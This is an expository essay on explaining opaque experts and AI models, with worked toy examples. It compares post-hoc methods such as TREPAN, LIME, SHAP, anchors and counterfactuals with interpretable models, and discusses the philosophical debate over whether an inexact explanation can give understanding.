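# Explaining an opaque expert or AI: a clearer account of the conclusion, or a simpler way of reaching it

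## Opaque experts and the two things an explanation can simplify

A person or a computer system is *opaque*, or a *black box*, when the people who rely on its conclusions cannot follow how it reached them from the evidence. Most patients cannot follow their doctors' reasoning, and almost nobody, engineers included, can follow how modern AI systems reach their conclusions, because programmers train these systems on examples instead of writing out their rules. One way to help is to leave the reasoning unchanged and add an account of the conclusion that outsiders can understand. The other is to replace the reasoning with a process simple enough for outsiders to follow. People call both of these "explanation", so they are easy to confuse.

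### A radiologist and a neural network

A radiologist calls a woman back for more tests because something on her mammogram seems wrong, though the radiologist cannot point to a lump. In another hospital, a neural network analyzes a man's electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and flags him for structural heart disease, a problem with the heart's valves, chambers or muscle. Neither patient can follow the reasoning behind the result.

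There is something behind the radiologist's hunch. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 200 mammograms to 23 breast specialists for half a second each and asked for a score from 0 (confident normal) to 100 (confident abnormal). The typical reader scored a mammogram with cancer above a normal one about 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On images from women who developed cancer later, with no visible sign of it yet, the figure was about 55%, which is small but better than chance. An earlier experiment, which *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes, asked radiologists to mark where the abnormality was after a half-second look. They could tell that something was there, but they located it no better than chance. So a radiologist with this kind of hunch may have no reason to give, even to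 a colleague. (The hunch is also shaky. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same images twice, and only 13 agreed with themselves well enough to meet the minimum standard.)

The network is real too. Researchers at NewYork-Presbyterian and Columbia University built it and called it EchoNext. *AI tool flags heart disease with 77% accuracy*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that it identified 77% of structural heart problems on 3,200 ECGs, while 13 cardiologists identified 64%. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, describe the input to the public version, EchoNext-Mini: ten seconds of signal from 12 leads at 250 readings a second, which makes 30,000 voltages, plus seven numbers such as age, sex and heart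 rate. The network outputs 12 probabilities, one for structural heart disease in general and 11 for particular conditions. Pierre Elias, who led the team, says in NewYork-Presbyterian's *Cardiology and Heart Surgery* that they can now diagnose conditions "that the human eye can't". If he is right, a cardiologist will not find the reason for such a diagnosis by studying the same tracing.

### Where the opacity comes from

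Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, separates three sources of opacity that call for different remedies: secrecy, an audience's lack of technical training, and complexity that even the builders can't understand.

Secrecy can make even a simple process opaque. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, report that this first version was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a patient's measurements into a probability. The model was proprietary, but anyone with the weights and a calculator could have reproduced a score. Publishing it would have made most of the process clear, at least to statisticians. The 2022 version adds up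 the outputs of many small decision trees, so it is complicated as well as proprietary. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals.

Publishing an expert's reasoning or a model does little for people who lack the training to follow it. Ross (2022) observes in *AI and the expert* that a doctor can make her reasoning clear to a patient only up to a point, because full transparency would require the patient to have something like the doctor's own education. Simple models have the same limitation. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) argues at length that whether people can understand a transparent model depends on their technical knowledge and their knowledge of the subject. A page of regression weights would therefore do little for a patient without that knowledge.

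Complexity is the hard case because it can leave a process opaque even when nothing is secret. Otabor and colleagues ran the released weights of EchoNext-Mini on 45,878 patients from a different hospital, and in a test their outputs matched the official software's exactly. They had complete access to the process but still no readable reason for any one patient's result. Fleisher describes the same problem in neural networks generally. The builders know how each unit works, how the units connect and which training procedure set the connections, yet they often cannot tell what a given unit contributes or which feature of the world it tracks. Even if they found out, the feature might be so odd that knowing it would not help much. The radiologist has a similar problem with her own perception. She is hiding nothing and is fully trained, but she still cannot say what she saw.

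### Changing the account or changing the process

Disclosure addresses secrecy, and teaching partly helps an untrained audience. When the process itself is too complex to follow, we can either give a more accessible account of the conclusion, which changes what the audience hears, or use a simpler process to reach it.

Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, set out the same two routes for AI. Engineers can use an *interpretable model*, which makes the decision itself and is simple enough for a person to follow. Or they can keep the complex model and add a *post-hoc explanation*, an account produced after the conclusion that doesn't change how the model reached it. This account often comes from a *surrogate model*, a simple model that engineers fit to imitate the complex one's outputs.

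The two can look identical to a patient. Suppose a man gets a letter that reads "high risk because of age and blood pressure", and that it could have come from either of two clinics.

The first clinic, by rule, classes anyone over 70 with a systolic pressure above 160 as high risk. Here the letter gives the whole reason, and if the man's pressure had been 150, he would not have received it.

The second clinic runs EchoNext-Mini, then feeds the network's results and the patients' charts to another program that looks for a simple pattern. The program finds that the network mostly flags older people with high blood pressure, and it prints the same sentence. But blood pressure is not among the network's inputs, so changing the figure in the man's chart from 170 to 120 would not change the network's result. The letter fairly describes who tends to get flagged, but it leaves out what the network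 responded to in his case.

Some real rules are about as short as the first clinic's. In the late 1970s, researchers in San Diego recorded 19 variables for each of 215 heart attack patients, and the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues used the data to build a test for who was at risk of dying within 30 days. According to the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, the test takes at most three questions, which cover the patient's lowest systolic pressure in the first 24 hours, the patient's age, and whether the patient has sinus tachycardia (a fast but regular heartbeat). An algorithm chose those questions from the data, so building the test was fairly technical, but using it is not. The answers to the questions are the complete reason for any verdict.

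The two routes overlap somewhat. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sorts methods by whether they answer "how does the model work?" or "what else can the model tell me?", but adds that the division is not absolute, since some after-the-fact analysis looks at the model's internal parameters. Interpretable models also vary. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a spectrum from models whose variables a person can take in together to models with only a light constraint, such as a risk score that must never fall as one input rises.

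Human experts have the same choice. The radiologist could write a paragraph afterwards about what might have bothered her, or she could work from a checklist instead of relying on the hunch. The checklist would be easy to follow, but it would leave out whatever prompted the hunch.

### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

People judge explanations by three standards. *Faithfulness* is how well the explanation describes what determined the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing its audience finds it. *Fidelity* is how often a surrogate model gives the same answer as the original, so a surrogate that agrees on 90 cases out of 100 has 90% fidelity.

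The second clinic's letter is unfaithful because it cites something the network never received. It is still plausible, since any doctor would expect age and blood pressure to matter for the heart, and the pattern behind it might also have high fidelity.

Rudin argues that this mistake has already happened in public. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. That does not follow. Age and criminal history both correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely copy one that does not. In Rudin's view COMPAS may well make no use of race beyond those correlations. (This doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, only that agreement between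 outputs is poor evidence about reasons.)

An explanation can be plausible and useful without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject user performance as a measure of faithfulness. They also reject human ratings of explanations, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

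That leaves indirect tests. A researcher can delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the answer changes, or scramble the model's weights and run the explanation method again. A method that gives the same output for the scrambled model explains nothing about the original, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, citing work from 2018. These tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree about the same explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

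Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any summary loses information, so it makes more sense to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. They add that a claim that some model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Researchers had made this claim about attention, the weights many language models use to combine information from different words, until later experiments cast doubt on whether those weights show why a model answered as it did.

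### What the explanation is for

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on what someone wants to do with it. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, point out that a system's builder wants to know whether it works as intended, while a person affected by its decisions wants to know whether they were treated fairly and what to do differently next time. At least four aims are worth distinguishing.

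- Predicting the system. An engineer wants to know what the model will do on the next case and where it will break. High fidelity goes a long way here, whatever features the surrogate uses, provided the engineer knows the range over which it holds. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to Newtonian physics, which works very well for people who know when to stop using it.
- Checking an answer. A doctor wants to know whether *this* diagnosis is right. The silly highlighter above would actually help with that. So would no explanation at all, if there is something to compare the answers with: Otabor and colleagues found that EchoNext-Mini gave an average probability of 40% for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, in a group where 5% had it, and they found this by looking at the patients' ultrasound results.
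- Learning about the world. Here the account has to be true of the model and the model has to be true of the world. Rudin warns that "explanation" in this field usually means only the first. Breiman's test offers some of both, since it suggests that three of the 19 variables matter a great deal for surviving a heart attack.
- Contesting a decision. A defendant who appeals against a stated reason needs it to be the real one. The man with the letter from the second clinic might work hard to bring his blood pressure down and find himself still on the list. (He should probably bring it down anyway.)

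People also want explanations because explanations make decisions easier to accept. Weld and Bansal give the example of a patient who learns that he must lose a kidney and asks why, even if he won't fully understand the answer. They also cite a finding that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely. An explanation only has to be plausible to have this effect, which is a good reason not to judge explanations by how much they reassure people.

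Researchers hold four competing positions on what to do with an opaque process that works well enough for people to want to use it. Fleisher would let people keep the process and add an explanation afterwards, because an inexact explanation can still give genuine understanding. Rudin would have them replace it, at least where the stakes are high, with a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. Others care less about how the process reached its answer than about whether the answer comes with steps that a less able judge can check. Ross draws on how patients already treat doctors to argue that people may rely on an opaque system without following its reasoning if they have other good grounds for trusting it.

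## How an account of a conclusion is built: local explanations and surrogate models

An opaque model's conclusions can usually be explained afterwards without looking inside the model. A program feeds it many inputs, records the outputs, and summarizes the pattern in a form people can read, such as a short formula or a rule. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, divide explanations into *global* ones, which cover a model as a whole, and *local* ones, which cover a single decision.

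It's easiest to see what such a summary keeps and loses on a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender scores each applicant's risk as

$$\text{score} = 10 + 20A + 10B + 40AB$$

and rejects anyone who scores above 50. A is 1 for people who have made a late payment and 0 for everyone else, and B works the same way for high debt. The lender also records C, which is 1 for people who applied online, but the formula doesn't use it. So there are eight possible applicants but only four different scores:

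| Applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 10 | approve |
| High debt only | 20 | approve |
| Late payment only | 30 | approve |
| Both | 80 | reject |

Dana has a late payment and high debt, and she applied online, so A = B = C = 1. She scores 80 and the lender rejects her. Anyone who can read the formula can see that the late payment adds 20 points, the debt adds 10, and the two together add another 40. From here on, assume that nobody can read the formula. The lender's staff can only submit real or invented applicants and look at their scores.

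### Global surrogates

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that approximates a trained neural network with a decision tree, a series of questions that ends in a classification. TREPAN builds the tree from the network's outputs, whether or not they are correct, while ordinary tree-building algorithms use past cases with known outcomes. It can also run the network to get as many outputs as it needs.

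The method starts with a tree that gives every case the same verdict, then repeatedly adds a question at the branch where doing so could most improve the match with the network. It chooses the branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. For the lender's model, a tree that approves everyone has a single branch. All applicants reach it, and the tree disagrees with the model on about a quarter of them, so the branch's priority is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25.

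Next TREPAN chooses the question. Ordinary algorithms choose badly near the bottom of a tree, because few past cases reach it, so TREPAN generates more. It draws a value for each feature from that feature's distribution in the training data, within the limits set by the answers to earlier questions, and has the network classify the result. Craven and Shavlik had it consider at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. Because it draws the features separately, some generated cases may combine values that never occur together in reality. The questions can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?", and for the lender's model one such question is enough: does the applicant have at least two of late payment and high debt? TREPAN stops dividing a branch once there is high statistical confidence that nearly all the cases there get the same answer, or when the whole tree reaches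 a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

Across four tasks, the trees' fidelity on new cases ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. On heart disease, the network was right about 84.5% of patients and TREPAN's tree about 81.8%, while a tree that a standard algorithm learned directly from the patient records was right about only 71.0%. A hospital could reasonably use TREPAN's tree in place of the network, and the tree would then be an interpretable model in its own right and no longer a surrogate. But wherever the two disagree, the tree falls short as an explanation of the network, because it gives reasons for an answer the network never gave. This happened in about one in seven cases on the task with the lowest fidelity, recognizing promoters (stretches of DNA that help switch genes on).

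*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a classifier, and applies it to classifiers that use BERT, a language model. The algorithm guarantees that, with high probability, the tree disagrees with the classifier on no more than a small share of cases.

A surrogate can also be a formula. Suppose the lender's staff fit the best additive formula to all eight scores, counting every applicant equally. Applicants with a late payment average 55 and the others average 15, so a late payment gets a weight of 40. Applicants with high debt average 50 and the others average 20, so high debt gets a weight of 30. C's weight and the constant are both zero, so the surrogate is 40A + 30B.

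This surrogate matches every decision, since only people with both problems score above 50, so its fidelity by the usual measure is 100%. It correctly shows that a late payment matters more than debt and that applying online doesn't matter. But it misses every score by 10 points, and it leaves out the most important fact about the model, which is that the two problems matter mainly in combination. A late payment always adds 40 points in the surrogate, but in the model it adds 20 for someone with low debt and 60 for someone with high debt.

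The tree shows that the two problems count together, but it contains no scores, so it cannot show how close anyone came to rejection. Both surrogates would also go wrong if the lender lowered its cutoff to 25 without refitting them. The tree would still approve people with a late payment and low debt, though the model would now reject them, and the additive formula would reject people whose only problem is high debt, though the model would still approve them. So even a surrogate that matches all of the model's decisions is only known to match them at the cutoff where it was tested.

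### LIME

There may be no short decision tree or formula that matches a large model on every input. One response is to explain a single decision. Weld and Bansal compare this to a doctor who explains the specific reasons for a patient's diagnosis without trying to pass on all her medical knowledge.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does this with a surrogate that only has to be accurate near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case x as

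$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here f is the opaque model, and g is a candidate explanation from some family G of simple models. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly g matches f, with the weights $\pi_x$ making mismatches near x count for more, and $\Omega$ penalizes complicated explanations. In the usual version g is a weighted sum of a few features, and LIME finds it in four steps:

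1. Make altered copies of the case by switching some of its features off at random. For a text this means deleting words, and for a picture it means graying out patches.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where D is its distance from the original and the user sets σ.
4. Select at most K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak features out of the formula, then fit the weights of those that remain by least squares.

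For Dana there are only eight possible copies, so the staff can use all of them instead of a random sample. If σ is such that each switched-off feature cuts a copy's weight to a third, the result is 50A + 40B − 12.5. Compared with the global formula, it does better on Dana and on people with one problem, and much worse on people unlike her:

| Applicant | Model | Global formula | LIME formula for Dana |
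|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems | 80 | 70 | 77.5 |
| Late payment only | 30 | 40 | 37.5 |
| High debt only | 20 | 30 | 27.5 |
| Neither problem | 10 | 0 | −12.5 |

The weights depend heavily on σ. With a very large σ, all the copies count equally and the late payment gets 40, as in the global formula. As σ shrinks, the late payment's weight rises toward 60, which is how far Dana's score would fall if her late payment disappeared and nothing else changed. LIME can therefore give any figure between 40 and 60 for the late payment, all of them correct. If the staff set K to 1, LIME keeps the late payment and drops the debt, so Dana's explanation leaves out half of the reason. Random sampling can also vary the results when there are too many copies to try them all. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that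 LIME's explanations carry uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

Even a rough list of weights can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that in one case the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of its data that the test accuracy did not reveal.

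LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the features it is given. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Graying out patches can't reveal that rule, because the sepia covers the whole photograph. They also acknowledge that a weighted sum may fit badly if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, as the lender's model is around Dana. But LIME can estimate how well its formula fits the altered copies, and an honest explanation would include that estimate.

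### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's users set its distance weights and complexity penalty by rule of thumb. As a result, the credits may not add up to the score. Dana's LIME formula gives her 77.5, which is 2.5 points below her score, and the difference is not credited to any feature. Their alternative, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

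To divide up Dana's score, start from a reference applicant with A = B = C = 0, who scores 10, and give that applicant Dana's features one at a time. If the late payment comes first, it raises the score from 10 to 30 and the debt then raises it from 30 to 80, so they add 20 and 50. If the debt comes first, it adds 10 and the late payment adds 60. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

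- Late payment: (20 + 60) / 2 = 40
- High debt: (50 + 10) / 2 = 30
- Applied online: 0, because it never changes the score

The three values add up to 70, exactly the gap between 10 and 80. In general, with F as the set of features and v(S) as the score when only the features in S are present,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

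The difference in brackets is what feature i adds when the features in S are already there. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that these are the only credits that satisfy three conditions at once. The credits must add up to the model's output. A feature that is absent from the case must get no credit. And if a model changes so that some feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, that feature's credit must not fall. They also found the distance weights that turn a LIME-style regression into a calculation of Shapley values. For a copy with s of its M features switched on, the weight is

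$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

This weight is infinite when every feature is on and when every feature is off, so the fitted formula must give the exact scores for Dana and the reference applicant. Dana's formula, 10 + 40A + 30B, correctly gives 80 for her and 10 for the reference applicant, but it overstates the score of anyone with just one of the two problems by 20 points.

Shapley values don't show the interaction between factors. The extra 40 points in Dana's score come from having both problems, and the method assigns 20 to each. She would get the same explanation from a lender whose formula was 10 + 40A + 30B, which has no interaction. The credits also don't show how much her score would change if she fixed one problem. Her debt has a credit of 30, but paying it off would lower her score by 50.

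The credits also depend on the reference. The staff could compare Dana with the average score of all eight applicants, which is 35. Applicants with a late payment average 55 and those with high debt average 50, so a late payment adds 20 if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the debt, an average of 25. For debt the figures are 15 and 25, an average of 20. The credits are then 25, 20 and 0, which add up to 45. Both sets of credits are correct, but one explains the difference between Dana's score of 80 and a spotless applicant's 10, while the other explains the difference between her score and the average of 35. A letter that gives the credits without the reference is therefore incomplete.

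Averaging raises another problem when features are correlated. Suppose that everyone with a late payment applies online and nobody else does, so that C always equals A. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected score given the values of the features in S. Then learning that Dana applied online is as informative as learning that she paid late, and the credits become 11.7 for the late payment, 21.7 for the debt and 11.7 for applying online, which the model never uses. The alternative is to fill in the missing features as though they were unrelated, a version that Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, describe as widely used. It restores the credits to 25, 20 and 0, but it requires scoring people who paid late and applied on paper, and this example has none. It's still the better choice for finding out what the model uses, because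 the other version mixes in facts about who applies.

Exact calculation is also impractical when there are many features, because it requires v(S) for every subset of them. Dana's three features have eight subsets, but the EchoNext-Mini heart network takes 30,007 numbers as input, which would mean $2^{30{,}007}$ subsets if each number counted as a feature. Programs therefore estimate the values from samples, or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

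### Anchors

A list of how much each feature contributed to one conclusion doesn't show how to apply it to other cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, make this criticism of LIME, their own earlier method. When they used it to explain how a network judged the sentence "This movie is not bad", it marked "not" as a positive word. A reader might wrongly expect "not" to be positive in "not good" as well.

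Their replacement is a rule, which they call an *anchor*, that is enough to fix the model's answer almost regardless of everything else. "If the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts a positive review" is one. They judge a rule R by two numbers. Its precision is how often the model gives cases that satisfy R the same answer as it gave the original case x:

$$\text{prec}(R) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } R\bigr)$$

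The coverage of a rule R is the share of all cases that satisfy it. Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the rule with the widest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95%.

The search begins with an empty rule, which covers everyone, and adds one condition at a time. For Dana, the empty rule has a precision of 25%, since the model rejects two of the eight applicants. "Late payment" and "high debt" each reach 50% alone. "Late payment and high debt" reaches 100% and covers a quarter of applicants, so the search stops. A real model has too many possible cases to check, so the program estimates precision by sampling. It uses a method developed for choosing among slot machines, which draws most of the samples for the rules still in contention.

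Dana's anchor shows that the model rejected her for the combination of a late payment and high debt, which the additive formulas hid. It also makes clear which applicants it applies to, but it doesn't explain the decisions for the other three quarters or show how far above 50 she scored. An applicant can also have more than one good anchor. For someone with neither problem, "no late payment" guarantees approval, and so does "no high debt", with the same precision and coverage. An explanation that gives only one of them leaves out a reason that would have been enough by itself.

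Ribeiro and colleagues also tried the method on a model of 400 decision trees that predicted which loans would go bad. For one applicant, the anchor was a credit score of 649 or less. For another, it combined a score between 649 and 699 with a range for the size of the loan. Anchors can also reveal a system's faults. When a system answered questions about a photograph of a dog, the anchor for one of its answers was the single word "What", and it answered "dog" even when asked "What floor is featured in this picture?"

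The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists practical limits of anchors. They need continuous quantities cut into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. Sampling takes a lot of computation, and for a complicated model the search may find no rule that is precise enough. Even an anchor with 95% precision can be wrong about one in 20 of the cases it covers. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, describe a stricter approach that uses logic to derive a minimal set of facts sufficient for the model's answer. Dana's anchor meets that standard because eight applicants are few enough to check.

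### Counterfactual explanations

Dana may care less about why the lender rejected her than about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation gives her that information. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who hears that the lender refused him a loan because his income was £30,000 and would have approved it if he had earned £45,000.

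To find such a statement, a program holds the model fixed and searches for an altered case x′ that gets the desired output y′ while staying as close as possible to the real case x:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term penalizes missing the target, and d measures how much has changed. The program solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to the target.

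Dana's counterfactuals can be found without a search. Without the late payment she would score 20, and without the high debt she would score 30. Either change gets her the loan, and the two are equally small. If the lender mentions only the late payment, the explanation is true but doesn't help her, because she can't undo a late payment and won't learn that paying down her debt would have worked. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several counterfactuals. It also takes both of Dana's to show that neither problem alone was enough for a refusal. But they don't include the scores or show the effect of changes that nobody tried.

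With continuous features, the answer depends on what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race, and asked what would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search produced students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4. After the researchers forced race to be either 0 or 1, it produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The cause was that grades vary over a much smaller range than exam scores, so changing them looked cheap. They got sensible answers by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies:

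$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Here $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median distance of feature k's values from their median. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares also tends to leave most features unchanged, which shortens the explanation. One student was now told that an exam score of 34.0 would have been enough.

For the two black students in the results, the counterfactual changed both their race, to white, and their exam score, which is direct evidence that the network used race in their cases. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score. All five results came from the same network, so a white student who inferred from this that race didn't matter would have been wrong. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual can show that a feature matters, but not that the features it leaves unchanged are irrelevant.

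The method is much less useful for images. Weld and Bansal show a picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change too small for anyone to see. The altered picture satisfies the formula for a counterfactual but explains nothing to a person. Wachter and colleagues attribute this to the search leaving the range of real images, so the altered case has to be possible as well as close to the original.

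### Which methods are in use

Some of the best figures on the use of explanation methods come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some method of explanation, and more than half used three or more. The most popular methods were feature importance, a general ranking of how much each input matters to a model (72%), and SHAP (64%). The most common kind of model was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and is hard to read directly.

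In *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues describe three after-the-fact methods for financial regulators: SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. They mention anchors in a footnote as an improved version of LIME. They warn that these explanations can be inaccurate and can change greatly after a small change in the input. In November 2026, Günther and colleagues still called local after-the-fact methods the most prominent way to get an explanation, but proved that several of them can be uninformative about complex models.

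Insurance supervisors have suggested that insurers might deploy a complex system only alongside a tool such as Shapley values or LIME. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues relay an example in which a customer might then be told that her premium depended 40% on her driving history, 30% on her vehicle and 20% on where she lives. In the same style, Dana's letter would attribute 57% of her extra risk to the late payment and 43% to her debt. Those are the correct Shapley shares when she is compared with the spotless applicant, but she could not tell from them that clearing the debt alone would have got her the loan.

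## The case for explaining after the fact: an inexact account can still give understanding

None of the simple formulas for the lender's model was exactly right. Even the one that gave Dana's exact score didn't show how much her two problems matter in combination. Critics of after-the-fact explanation think errors like these disqualify an explanation, because an account that doesn't describe what the model did is only a story about it. Defenders reply that scientists often learn from inaccurate models.

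### The rationalization objection

Fleisher calls the critics' complaint the *rationalization objection* and sets it out as an argument with three premises:

1. The explaining model does not compute the same function as the original.
2. The explaining model sometimes disagrees with the original.
3. An explaining model with both of these faults probably doesn't give a significant degree of understanding.

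If all three are true, after-the-fact explanations are probably not worth much. Some critics have been harsher. In 2021 Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, called such explanations "fool's gold" and said they leave people with "ersatz understanding", because the reasons an explanation gives need not have caused the prediction.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. He thinks they have to be true of any useful surrogate, because a simple model that always agreed with the complex one would make the complex one unnecessary. He rejects the third premise because he thinks ordinary science refutes it.

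His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its temperature T and the amount of gas n (R is a constant). The theory behind the law treats molecules as taking up almost no space and never attracting one another. No real gas is like that. The van der Waals equation corrects for both errors:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

Here a measures how strongly the molecules attract each other and b measures how much space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide in a 25-litre container at 27°C, the simple law gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres and the corrected one gives 0.981, a difference of less than half a percent. With the same gas squeezed into a quarter of a litre, the simple law gives 98 atmospheres and the corrected one 61. The corrected equation also shows why the simple law works at large volumes. As V grows,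 the attraction term shrinks toward zero and nb becomes tiny compared with V, which leaves PV = nRT. So a student who learns the simple law learns something true about thin gases, that the forces between molecules hardly affect the pressure.

Some useful models leave out things that do matter. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will often regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. Biologists explain how this could evolve with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by refusing to help in any single round, but both do better over many rounds if they return each other's help. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, and both facts affect which traits spread. Fleisher, who takes the example from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, argues that biologists leave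 these facts out on purpose, because including them would make the long-term benefit of sharing harder to see.

On Fleisher's account, a model like this gives understanding if it contains information about a causal pattern behind the event and people can use that information, for example to work out what would happen if one of the causes changed. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. It differs from the feeling of having understood, which a false story can produce just as well.

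### Does understanding require truth?

Philosophers call a state *factive* if a person can be in it only when the relevant claims are true. Knowledge is factive, since nobody can know that Paris is in Spain. Philosophers of science have traditionally held that explanation is factive too. Páez (2020) points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that if explanations didn't have to be true, we would have to say that phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, explained fire.

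Páez thinks nobody can meet that condition for a single decision by a deep neural network, because it would mean tracing the decision through millions of interdependent values. He therefore proposes aiming for understanding instead, and argues that understanding is not always factive, meaning that it doesn't always require a true account.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has a good example against the idea that an inexact account can give understanding. A man who believes that vandals burned down his house, when the real cause was faulty wiring, clearly doesn't understand why it burned down. Páez answers with an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to say that this rules out her understanding the collapse.

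Both examples seem right, and they are compatible because the homeowner is wrong about the cause, while the engineer is wrong only about effects far too small to bring down a bridge. Some philosophers, called moderate factivists, say that an account's central claims must be true but the rest need not be. Páez makes a similar point with a subway map, which distorts the distances and the routes of the tunnels but must show the lines, stations and interchanges correctly.

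This is a reasonable standard for after-the-fact explanations as well. LIME inaccurately represents a network as a weighted sum, and that error may be harmless, but the explanation has to be right about which inputs mattered. The second clinic's letter blamed a blood pressure reading that the heart network never received, which is the same kind of mistake the man makes when he blames vandals.

### LIME as an idealized model

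An *idealization* is a deliberate distortion in a model, and Fleisher says idealizations help in three ways. They make the model simple enough to follow, they show what makes no difference by setting it to an obviously false value such as zero, and they keep attention on one causal pattern among many. He argues that LIME does all three. Its formula is simple enough for a person to work through on paper, it gives unimportant features a weight of zero or grays them out in a picture, and it covers only small changes to the case, which are usually the ones people can make.

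He illustrates this with a classifier that was good at telling wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME showed that it relied on the snow in the background. The classifier doesn't calculate anything like LIME's weighted sum, but its developers still learned something true and important about it, and could predict that it would fail on huskies in snow.

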